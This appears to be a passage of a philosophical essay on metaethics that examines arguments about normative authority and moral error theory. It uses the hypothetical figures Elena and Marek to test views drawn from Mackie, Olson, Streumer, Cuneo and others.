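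The example shows convincingly that a person can choose well without using a normative concept. A good friend usually visits you in hospital because you are ill, without first concluding that they ought to visit. But the third desire already ranks the driver above the money, so the example describes someone who doesn't need to ask McPherson's question. You do ask it, because you are torn and don't know whether your desires are in the right proportion. Caligula could also reason smoothly from a desire to hurt people whenever this doesn't hurt him. Howard and Laskowski would say that the virtuous person's desires match her reasons and his don't. That may well be right, but then her choice is better than Caligula's because of the weight of her reasons, not because of how she deliberates.

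### Looking for Oxford University

Howard and Laskowski also argue that the idea of authority is misleading. They borrow Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and then asks where the university is. Ryle called this a category mistake, because the visitor treats the university as one more thing alongside the colleges. Howard and Laskowski think a student would make the same mistake by learning about the reasons not to lie, to be fair and to protect people from harm, and then asking where the moral normativity is. They think the same of anyone who looks for authority in addition to the weighty reasons against drunk driving.

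Ryle's visitor is wrong about what kind of thing Oxford University is, but the university exists. If the comparison is accurate, authority also exists, and consists in reasons. Listing the rules of schmess doesn't show anyone a reason, just as a tour of a pub and a bus station wouldn't show the visitor the university. The visitor can't know that the tour was complete without knowing which buildings belong to the university.

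Another objection is that no considerations are distinctively authoritative. Pain and promises are moral considerations, and your own pleasure is a prudential one. When you decide between the driver and the cash, you weigh considerations of these kinds and don't find a third kind that settles the matter. This accurately describes how people deliberate, but McPherson thinks of authority as the role of settling conflicts between standards, not as another consideration to weigh. The objection therefore works only if every kind of normativity needs its own kind of consideration, which is true on the subset view and false on the domain view.

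Howard and Laskowski connect this requirement to Reasons First, the theory that facts about reasons explain all other normative truths. If that theory is true, moral reasons must differ from reasons of etiquette because of ordinary differences between the facts themselves, such as that one act would hurt someone and another would only offend them. An authoritative kind of normativity would then need its own class of facts, and there seems to be none. Someone who believes in authority therefore can't stay neutral about Reasons First. Howard and Laskowski acknowledge that this conflict doesn't show whether Reasons First or the belief in authority is false.

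Howard and Laskowski's most striking charge is that it would be immoral to care about authority. They suppose that ideally good people care about something for its own sake only if it is normatively fundamental. If authority settles conflicts between all other norms, it is more fundamental than they are, so good people would ultimately care about authority. They find this "totally unacceptable", because good people care about pleasure, pain and promises. In an earlier draft of the chapter, Howard and Laskowski (2023) also doubted that facts about authority could add anything to the moral reasons to be patient with your children.

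Kolodny made a similar complaint about people who value coherence for its own sake, and it is a fair complaint about anyone who stays with the driver merely to comply with an authoritative norm. But it relies on the assumption that good people's motives match the order of explanation, and there is little reason to accept this. A doctor can care about a patient's breathing without caring about the chemistry that explains why breathing matters. The assumption also causes trouble for Reasons First. If facts about what is a reason for what are fundamental, then good people should care most about the fact that the driver's pain is a reason, rather than about the pain. Howard and Laskowski could answer that the pain itself is the reason. A defender of authority can similarly answer that the pain itself has authority.

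### Authority as weight

The subset view seems to relocate authority rather than remove it. Howard and Laskowski wrote in the earlier draft that "the authority is right there, in the reasons themselves". They omit this sentence from the later version but still say that on the subset view all normativity is authoritative "in varying degrees". The chapter's subtitle takes up the anarchist slogan "no gods, no masters", but in the accompanying political comparison public offices get their power from the people they serve, so their authority is derivative but not an illusion.

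This version of authority has an advantage over McPherson's. McPherson and Plunkett observe that some norms seem to have more authority than others, even if none has it fully. For example, morality and prudence both seem to have more than Lyra's hat rule. McPherson's account is about settling conflicts, which is all or nothing, so it doesn't obviously explain these comparisons. If authority is weight, we should expect them.

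McPherson and Plunkett also discuss Howard and Laskowski's suggestion that the idea of a reason gets its meaning partly from the job it does in people's thinking. They find it implausible that every use of "reason" has this job, since talk of "mafia reasons" doesn't. They also think that an exact description of the job would help to explain what an authoritative reason is, rather than show that the idea is useless. This seems right. Howard and Laskowski need a notion of a reason that applies to the deaths drunk drivers cause but not to just anything that some standard favours.

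The norm of winking every thirty seconds shows why. If it gave everyone even a very weak reason, so would every other norm, and Case objected to Tiffany's pluralism for producing too many reasons in this way. It is much more plausible that the winking norm gives nobody any reason. In that case it is only formally normative, while considerations that do enter a person's stock of reasons have some authority. Howard and Laskowski no longer name this distinction, but their idea of a stock of reasons still depends on it.

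The explanation of why drunk driving is serious also depends on a substantive source. Drunk driving kills people, and the pawn move breaks the rules of chess. By the standards of chess, the pawn move is the mistake and the deaths are irrelevant. The deaths explain why drunk driving is really worse only because they matter far more than the rules of a game. Nearly everyone agrees that they do, and calling them authoritative doesn't clarify why. Their importance doesn't come from the form of a rule. Howard and Laskowski located normativity in pleasure, pain, promises and the conventions people live by, which are substantive sources.

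The subset view alone doesn't specify what these sources are. Street could accept it and still hold that Caligula ought, all things considered, to torture people, because she thinks all his reasons come from what he values. Howard and Laskowski would reject that conclusion, because they think moral reasons apply to everyone, including people who don't care about them. They may be right, but they can't show it by adding up Caligula's reasons, since the disagreement is about whether his victims' pain is one of those reasons.

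## A person who concludes that nothing has authority

Elena has read Foot, Street and Eklund, and now thinks no norm has authority. She still accepts that moving a pawn three squares breaks the rules of chess, and that drunk driving is immoral and kills people. But she no longer thinks anyone robustly ought to do, believe or feel anything. She goes further than Woods, who doubted whether morality gives reasons by itself but kept the general reasons that come from desire or value. Her friend Marek asks whether there is any reason to believe her conclusion. If she says yes, she seems to accept at least one robust norm, but if she says no, he wonders why he should take her conclusion seriously.

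### Three ways to deny authority

Elena might mean that talk of authority is meaningless. McPherson and Plunkett compare this view to saying the same of Lewis Carroll's "slithy toves", a phrase that people can recite although it doesn't refer even to an imaginary animal. Baker's argument that every explanation of an ought simpliciter is circular or changes the subject gives some support to this view. But if "morality has authority" is meaningless, so is "morality has no authority". Elena then hasn't reached a conclusion that Marek could ask about, and she could only stop using the word "authority".

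Elena might mean instead that the idea of authority makes sense but nothing has it, just as the idea of a largest prime makes sense but no such number exists. If there were a largest prime, multiplying together all the primes up to it and adding 1 would give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Its prime factors would then have to be larger than the largest prime, which is impossible. Nobody could follow this proof without understanding what a largest prime would be. In the same way, Elena has to understand what authority would be to argue that nothing has it.

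Or she might mean only that there are many standards and none is privileged, as in Tiffany's pluralism. Someone who believes this needn't accuse anyone of a mistake. If Marek says you ought to stay with an injured driver, he may just mean that morality requires it, which is true. An error theorist thinks people usually mean more than this, and that what they mean is false.

According to error theory, judgments about robust norms are beliefs that ascribe a special status to acts or attitudes, but nothing has this status. Elena holds this view.

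### Mackie's strange demands

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument for an error theory about morality in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that when we make moral judgments, we claim that some acts are objectively demanded of us, whatever we want, and that such demands would be too "queer" to exist. He knew that it sounds paradoxical to deny that murder is wrong, but he thought it "in the end less paradoxical" than accepting what moral claims imply (quoted in a review of *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*).

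Olson (2014), in *Moral Error Theory*, finds four arguments about queerness in Mackie and defends only one. Evers's review of *Moral Error Theory* explains what Olson thinks is wrong with the others:

- **Necessary connections:** If happiness makes acts right, then rightness and happiness necessarily go together, although they are distinct properties. Olson replies that a ban on all such connections is a controversial principle of general metaphysics, and that the case against morality shouldn't depend on it.
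- **Knowledge:** People would have to know substantive moral truths without observation. But much philosophical knowledge seems to be like this, including any knowledge that there are no abstract objects.
- **Motivation:** Knowing a moral fact would have to guarantee that a person is motivated by it. It is far from clear that moral facts would have this power.

The argument that Olson keeps is about reasons. Suppose I have a headache, and this is a reason for you to offer me an aspirin. Olson, in *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, points out that there is nothing puzzling about the headache or the offer. What puzzles many philosophers is the relation between them, the headache's *counting in favour* of the offer. We can explain a chess player's reason to move a pawn by the rules of the game and the position on the board, and a writer's reason not to split an infinitive by the conventions of grammar.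 Normative realists hold that no such explanation is available for the headache. Olson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If there are moral facts, some facts count in favour of acts irreducibly. Their doing so doesn't consist in the act's satisfying a desire, complying with a norm or fulfilling a role.
2. Irreducible favouring is queer.
3. So if there are moral facts, they involve something queer.

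This doesn't show that there are no moral facts, since queer things might exist. Olson therefore adds that we can explain why people make moral judgments without supposing that any of them are true. For example, moral thinking may have evolved because it helped people coordinate. A theory without irreducible reasons is then simpler and explains just as much.

As Evers observes, Olson grants that realists can reasonably deny that irreducible reasons are queer. The argument against such reasons then seems to rest entirely on simplicity. This seems right, and it makes Elena's case weaker than a proof, but simplicity is still a respectable ground for rejecting something. Enoch thinks that we need irreducible reasons in order to deliberate, even if we don't need them to explain why anyone believes anything.

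Evers also doubts the claim that moral facts require irreducible reasons. Olson supports it by pointing out that people argue about morality even with opponents who don't share their basic values, as if some truth bound both sides. Finlay had answered that we rarely meet anyone who shares so few of our values. Olson mentions conservatives and feminists, or socialists and neo-liberals, but Evers thinks that even these opponents may share enough values to make arguing worthwhile. Olson also suggests that moral thinking would regulate behaviour better if people took its reasons to be objective. Evers asks us to imagine someone who believes that no human made the rules of etiquette. Whether she would follow them more closely probably depends on whether the people around her enforce them.

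These doubts matter less to Elena than to Olson. If "wrong" just means "contrary to standards we share", many moral judgments are true, but it doesn't follow that anyone robustly ought to comply with those standards. She still needs an argument against people like Street, who think that authority is real and reduces to facts about a person's attitudes, because Olson's argument doesn't rule that out.

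### Streumer's argument by elimination

In *Unbelievable Errors*, Streumer (2017) defends an error theory about all normative judgments, including judgments about reasons for belief and about taking the means to one's ends. He argues that all the alternatives fail.

Streumer's case against irreducible normative properties starts from the idea that two acts can't differ in whether they are right unless they also differ in some descriptive way. If we took a complete description of every possible right act and its circumstances, and joined these descriptions with "or", the result would fit all possible right acts and no others. Streumer also holds that properties that necessarily belong to the same things are the same property. It follows that if there is a property of rightness, it is a descriptive one.

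The weak point is the principle about properties, which is also part of Williamson's theory. The principle implies that the two properties in the Hades example are the same property. Streumer argues that rival principles count too many properties or too few, and that the apparent counterexamples fail. But a realist who is sure that a god's temper has nothing to do with the nature of reasons can fairly say that the example refutes the principle.

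Streumer argues against reducible normative properties on the grounds that nothing could make a normative word refer to one descriptive property instead of another. One proposal is that "right" refers to whatever its users would apply it to in certain conditions, such as when they are calm and know all the facts. Then "torture is right" would be true in a community of calm and well-informed Caligulas, and Streumer thinks it is obviously false. He is entitled to say so, because all such judgments are false on his theory. The other proposal is that "right" refers to whatever people would apply it to when judging *as they ought to*. This avoids the bad result, but we then have to explain what "ought" refers to, which raises the same problem.

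Street would accept the first proposal, or something close to it, along with what it implies about Caligula, so Streumer's argument won't persuade her. But it does show that Elena has to deny that a community's or a person's own outlook could make torture what they robustly ought to do.

The remaining alternative is that normative judgments are attitudes such as approval, not beliefs. Streumer objects that when two people make conflicting normative judgments, at most one is correct, whereas you can like liquorice and I can dislike it without either of us being incorrect. Defenders of this view can reply that "at most one is correct" itself expresses an attitude, namely disapproval of both approving and disapproving of the same thing. Streumer thinks this leaves something out, but he doesn't say what.

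### Neither wrong nor permissible

If Streumer is right, no act has any normative property, so lying is neither wrong nor permissible, and the same goes for everything else anyone could do. Streumer's post for Oxford University Press, *Are there true philosophical theories that we cannot believe?*, explains that it would be a mistake to infer "lying is permissible" from "lying isn't wrong", because calling lying permissible also ascribes a normative property to it.

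Some critics think the error theory is incoherent, because "permissible" just means "not wrong". If so, the theory implies both that there are no normative truths and that everything is permissible, which is itself a normative truth. In *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, Streumer and Wodak (2023) reply that the principle connecting the two words is much more contentious than people assume.

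Lyra's treehouse suggests why. Before she made any rules, no club rule banned or allowed bare heads. We could call bare heads "permissible" then if we only meant that nothing ruled them out. Elena can say that lying is permissible in this thin sense, but not that an authoritative norm gives people the freedom to lie. People often take error theory to be a licence, but someone who reasons "nothing is really wrong, so I am entitled to take the money" still assumes one robust norm, a permission to take it, after giving up the others.

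### From morality to belief

Marek's question is the main difficulty for Elena. Terence Cuneo developed it at length in *The Normative Web* (2007). Cuneo's main argument, as Lenman's review of *The Normative Web* sets it out, begins with three claims:

1. There are epistemic facts only if there are moral facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts too.

Epistemic facts are facts about which beliefs are justified, irrational or supported by reasons. Cuneo defends the first claim by arguing that epistemic facts share the features that critics find objectionable in moral facts. If Marek sees smoke pouring from a window, he seems to have a reason to believe that there is a fire, even if he would prefer not to. This reason is as inescapable as any moral reason, and as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world. Cuneo also points out that people argue endlessly about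 whether religious beliefs are credible, just as they do about morality.

Cuneo defends the second claim in an interview with 3:16 AM, saying that denying it has a very serious drawback, because no belief could then be irrational or justified. The drawback seems especially serious for a philosopher with a theory to defend. If error theorists say that there is reason to believe their theory, they contradict it. If they say there isn't, the theory is "toothless", because nobody makes a rational mistake by rejecting it.

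Zhou and Borchert point out in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* that the error theory implies only that, if it is true, there is no reason to believe it. It doesn't imply its own falsity, as a self-contradictory theory would. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so the proof about primes would be sound even if nobody had any reason to accept it. Elena can therefore tell Marek that her argument is sound and her conclusion true, and also deny that he robustly ought to believe either.

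She can also point out that if Marek makes no robust mistake by rejecting the theory, she makes none by accepting it. He can't object that she has no reason for her belief, because that objection would depend on the robust norms that she denies.

Streumer adds that the problem is conditional. Only someone who already accepts the theory can infer from "if the theory is true, there is no reason to believe it" that there is no reason to believe it. Chevarie-Cossette (2019) calls this response partly right. It allows someone who is still undecided to look for reasons in the ordinary way, but it doesn't help Elena, who has made up her mind.

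### Evidence as a formal standard

Elena might prefer to tell Marek that the evidence supports her conclusion. Olson thinks that error theorists can say this, because evidence consists of facts that reliably indicate other facts, and isn't normative. Lenman similarly suggests that much of our talk of reasons for belief may mean only that one thing raises the probability of another. Suppose that a valley has a fire on 1 day in 100, and that Marek would see smoke on 9 in 10 of the days with a fire and 1 in 10 of the days without one. When he sees smoke, the probability of a fire rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12. This fact about smoke and fire would hold even if nobody robustly ought to believe anything.

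An example from Lenman shows how such facts can matter to people without having authority. A book accurately describes which methods catch the most fish. Highly intelligent cows admire the research but have no practical interest in it, because they eat grass. Intelligent seals find the same book fascinating because they want fish. On this view, people care about evidence because they want to get things right, and almost everyone wants that, since false beliefs get in the way of nearly everything else.

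Cuneo objects to making reasons for belief depend on what people want. Suppose I want to always think the worst of you, and then I see you rescue children from a fire. My belief that you are brave is justified, even though it frustrates my aim. Olson's view can account for most of this. The rescue is evidence of your courage whatever I want, and my belief meets the standard of following the evidence. Whether I have a further, practical reason to care about that standard depends on my aims.

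Zhou and Borchert think that even practical reasons of this kind need something irreducible. If you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, you have a reason to read the textbook tonight, even if you want to watch television. They argue that if this reason were only a desire and a fact about how to satisfy it, nobody could fail to be practically rational. Someone who didn't open the book would just lack the desire to pass, want something else more, or not see that reading would help them pass.

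But a person can fail by a formal standard, just as Maya fails by the standard of taking the means to her ends. Zhou and Borchert object that this isn't *genuine* normativity, and Elena agrees. Their argument is a problem for someone who wants to deny irreducible reasons and keep robust reasons based on desires, but it doesn't refute someone who gives up both.

They have a better objection to the idea that evidence is just whatever reliably indicates the truth. At a party, a Ouija board gets many ordinary questions wrong and then gives someone the winning lottery numbers. Unknown to everyone, the board has a magical connection to the lottery. A person who believed its numbers would still be irrational. Elena could answer by choosing a more complicated but equally formal standard that takes account of what the person knows, including the board's poor record that evening.

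The hard part is choosing a standard. Elena's theory, unlike a fire in a valley, is presumably a necessary truth if it is true at all, so nothing indicates it by being more common when it is true than when it is false. Her case rests on simplicity and on the weakness of rival views. Marek can use a standard that gives more weight to firm ordinary judgments, such as that a person in pain has reason to believe that they are in pain. Zhou and Borchert compare this with how people reasonably respond to Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nothing moves. Someone who can't find the flaw in the reasoning still does better to trust that things move.

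The evidence counts against Elena by Marek's standard but for her by her own. If they disagreed about whether to heed smoke, she could point out that people who ignore it get burned, which he doesn't want. They have no such test here. If her conclusion follows from premises he accepts, she can show him that, but if he would rather give up a premise than accept the conclusion, she can't say that he robustly ought not to.

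### Keeping reasons for belief

Those who are error theorists only about morality can also deny that moral and epistemic norms must either both be real or both be unreal. Olson suggested in 2018 that epistemic norms reduce to the function of belief, which is to help people navigate and explain the world, and that moral norms have no similar basis. Zhou and Borchert answer that Copp gives morality a function too, that of helping people live together. If having a function is enough to make norms of belief real, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for moral norms, in which case error theory about morality is false.

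Christopher Cowie's 2014 defence allows that moral and epistemic reasons are equally strange, but holds that we should accept epistemic reasons and reject moral ones because only the denial of epistemic reasons defeats itself. Cowie compares epistemic reasons with numbers. A philosopher who is suspicious of everything outside space and time may still accept numbers, and nothing else of that kind, because science can't do without them.

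Zhou and Borchert reply with a story about Alice, who rejects both ghosts and ghouls because nothing spooky exists. If scientific evidence then means she has to accept ghosts, she can't go on rejecting ghouls merely because they are spooky. This reply is decisive against the claim that irreducible reasons *couldn't* exist. It is less effective against Olson's version, in which strangeness and complexity count against a thing's existence but can be outweighed. On that version, someone can accept one strange thing and still count strangeness as a reason to reject another.

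The trouble with Cowie's defence is that denying epistemic reasons seems toothless rather than self-defeating. Toothlessness is inconvenient for a philosopher who wants to persuade people. But numbers are worth positing because they help explain the world, and it isn't clear that avoiding an inconvenience is as good a ground for positing epistemic reasons.

Cowie has also posed a dilemma for people like Cuneo. If epistemic reasons are just relations of evidential support, an error theorist can accept them, and nothing follows about moral reasons. If they are more than that, it is much less obvious that they exist, so comparing them with moral reasons no longer makes error theory look absurd. The dilemma is persuasive. Marek is certain that smoke is evidence of fire, but he may be less certain that an authoritative norm requires him to follow evidence.

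Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, limits the error theory differently, by denying only irreducible "second-personal" reasons. These are reasons that come from one person's standing to demand something of another, as when you tell someone to get off your foot. Marek's reason to believe there is a fire comes from the smoke and not from anyone's standing to demand something of him, so Rowland's view doesn't deny it.

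None of this helps Elena unless she gives up her conclusion that there are no robust reasons at all. Cowie's 2014 defence and Rowland's both allow for robust reasons to believe things. If she accepted this more modest theory, she could answer yes to Marek's question.

### A theory that nobody can believe

Streumer replies to all these objections that Elena doesn't really believe her conclusion. He thinks we can't believe something while explicitly thinking that there is no reason to believe it. If you came to think there was no reason to believe that Socrates was a philosopher, you would stop believing it. Anyone who understands the error theory knows it implies that there is no reason to believe it, so Streumer concludes that nobody can believe it, including himself.

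People can come close to believing the whole theory, however. Elena might think the arguments together *seem* to show the theory is true, or she might believe different parts of it at different times. On Monday she could reject moral reasons because the evidence is against them, and on Tuesday, while thinking about something else, she could reject reasons for belief.

In *On Believing the Error Theory*, Hyun and Sampson (2014) dispute the claim that no one can believe the error theory, as do Zhou and Borchert. Streumer partly stipulates what counts as belief. For example, he requires great confidence, whereas in the ordinary sense someone can believe that a jar contains 354 jelly beans without being very confident. A reader of Streumer's post mentioned religious people who take pride in believing without evidence, but that example is weaker because they may think that faith itself gives them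 a reason.

Streumer thinks it counts in the theory's favour that we cannot believe it. This would explain why the theory strikes everyone as false, so Marek's confidence that he has reason to believe he is in pain would no longer be evidence against it. Bruno (2020), in *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection*, answers that one can object to the theory without ever having to believe it. For example, one might argue that people in pain have reason to believe that they are in pain, that they would have no such reason if Streumer's arguments were all sound, and that his arguments are therefore not all sound. Marek can believe every step. Streumer's explanation of why people reject the theory may be correct, but it gives Marek no ground for giving up the first step, which he accepted before he had heard of the theory.

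### What is left to act on

Elena sees a child drowning in a pond. She wants the child to live, she knows that the child will die unless someone wades in, and nobody else is near. All of this is as true as it was before she read any philosophy, and it is enough to make her wade in. She can also truly say that morality requires the rescue and that etiquette has no rule about her shoes. Error theory leaves the formal standards, the desires and the causal facts in place.

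Elena's view does rule out the robust version of the instrumental norm. Wading in is the only way to save the child, but on her view it isn't a fact that she robustly ought to take the means to what she wants. On a theory like Streumer's, desires don't give people real reasons any more than morality does, though error theorists sometimes write as if they did. A person who acts on her desires is no more justified, in the robust sense, than one who acts on a rule about hats.

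Streumer points out that the common argument for giving up moral judgments if they are all false relies on the premise that we should give up false beliefs. That premise is itself a normative judgment, so it is false if his theory is true. If Elena says that people ought to give up moral judgments, she could mean "ought" formally, since false beliefs violate a standard of accuracy, but that standard has no more authority than morality. Or she could mean that giving them up would serve her ends, which depends on the consequences.

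Olson treats it that way. He doubts that moral language does more harm than good, so he sees no case for abolishing it. He also rejects treating morality as a fiction, because people would constantly have to fight their tendency to believe moral claims. He recommends that error theorists keep their moral beliefs in daily life and set them aside when doing philosophy. If Elena has promised to help Marek move house but would prefer to stay in bed, believing that she *has* to go will help her get up. Olson can offer this only as sensible advice for someone who wants to keep promises. It also works only if she can forget her philosophy in daily life, which most people seem able to do.

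A reader asked Streumer what his theory means for a man deciding whether to lie to his wife about her haircut. Streumer replied that coming close to believing the theory will probably make people slightly less confident in their normative judgments, but not enough to give any up, and that it affects all such judgments equally. It doesn't affect desires in the same way, though, so a man who becomes slightly less sure that lying is wrong, but is just as keen to avoid a quarrel, may lie when he wouldn't have before.

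*Ethics Without Errors*, a thesis on error theory, argues that people can't do without ethical talk in practice, and that an error theory therefore can't apply to all of it. Elena can agree that she needs moral words to make promises, complain and plan with other people. But needing moral talk doesn't make its claims true, and she doesn't object to moral talk that involves no claim to authority.

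Elena loses a certain kind of criticism, including criticism of herself. Suppose a stranger had walked past the pond to keep his shoes dry. She can say that he acted immorally, that she is horrified, and that she would have stopped him from leaving if she could. If he cares about morality or about children, she can show him that he has failed by a standard he accepts. But if he cares about neither, she can't add that he was wrong to care so little. She also can't say that people ought to have her concern for the child, though she may be very glad to have it.
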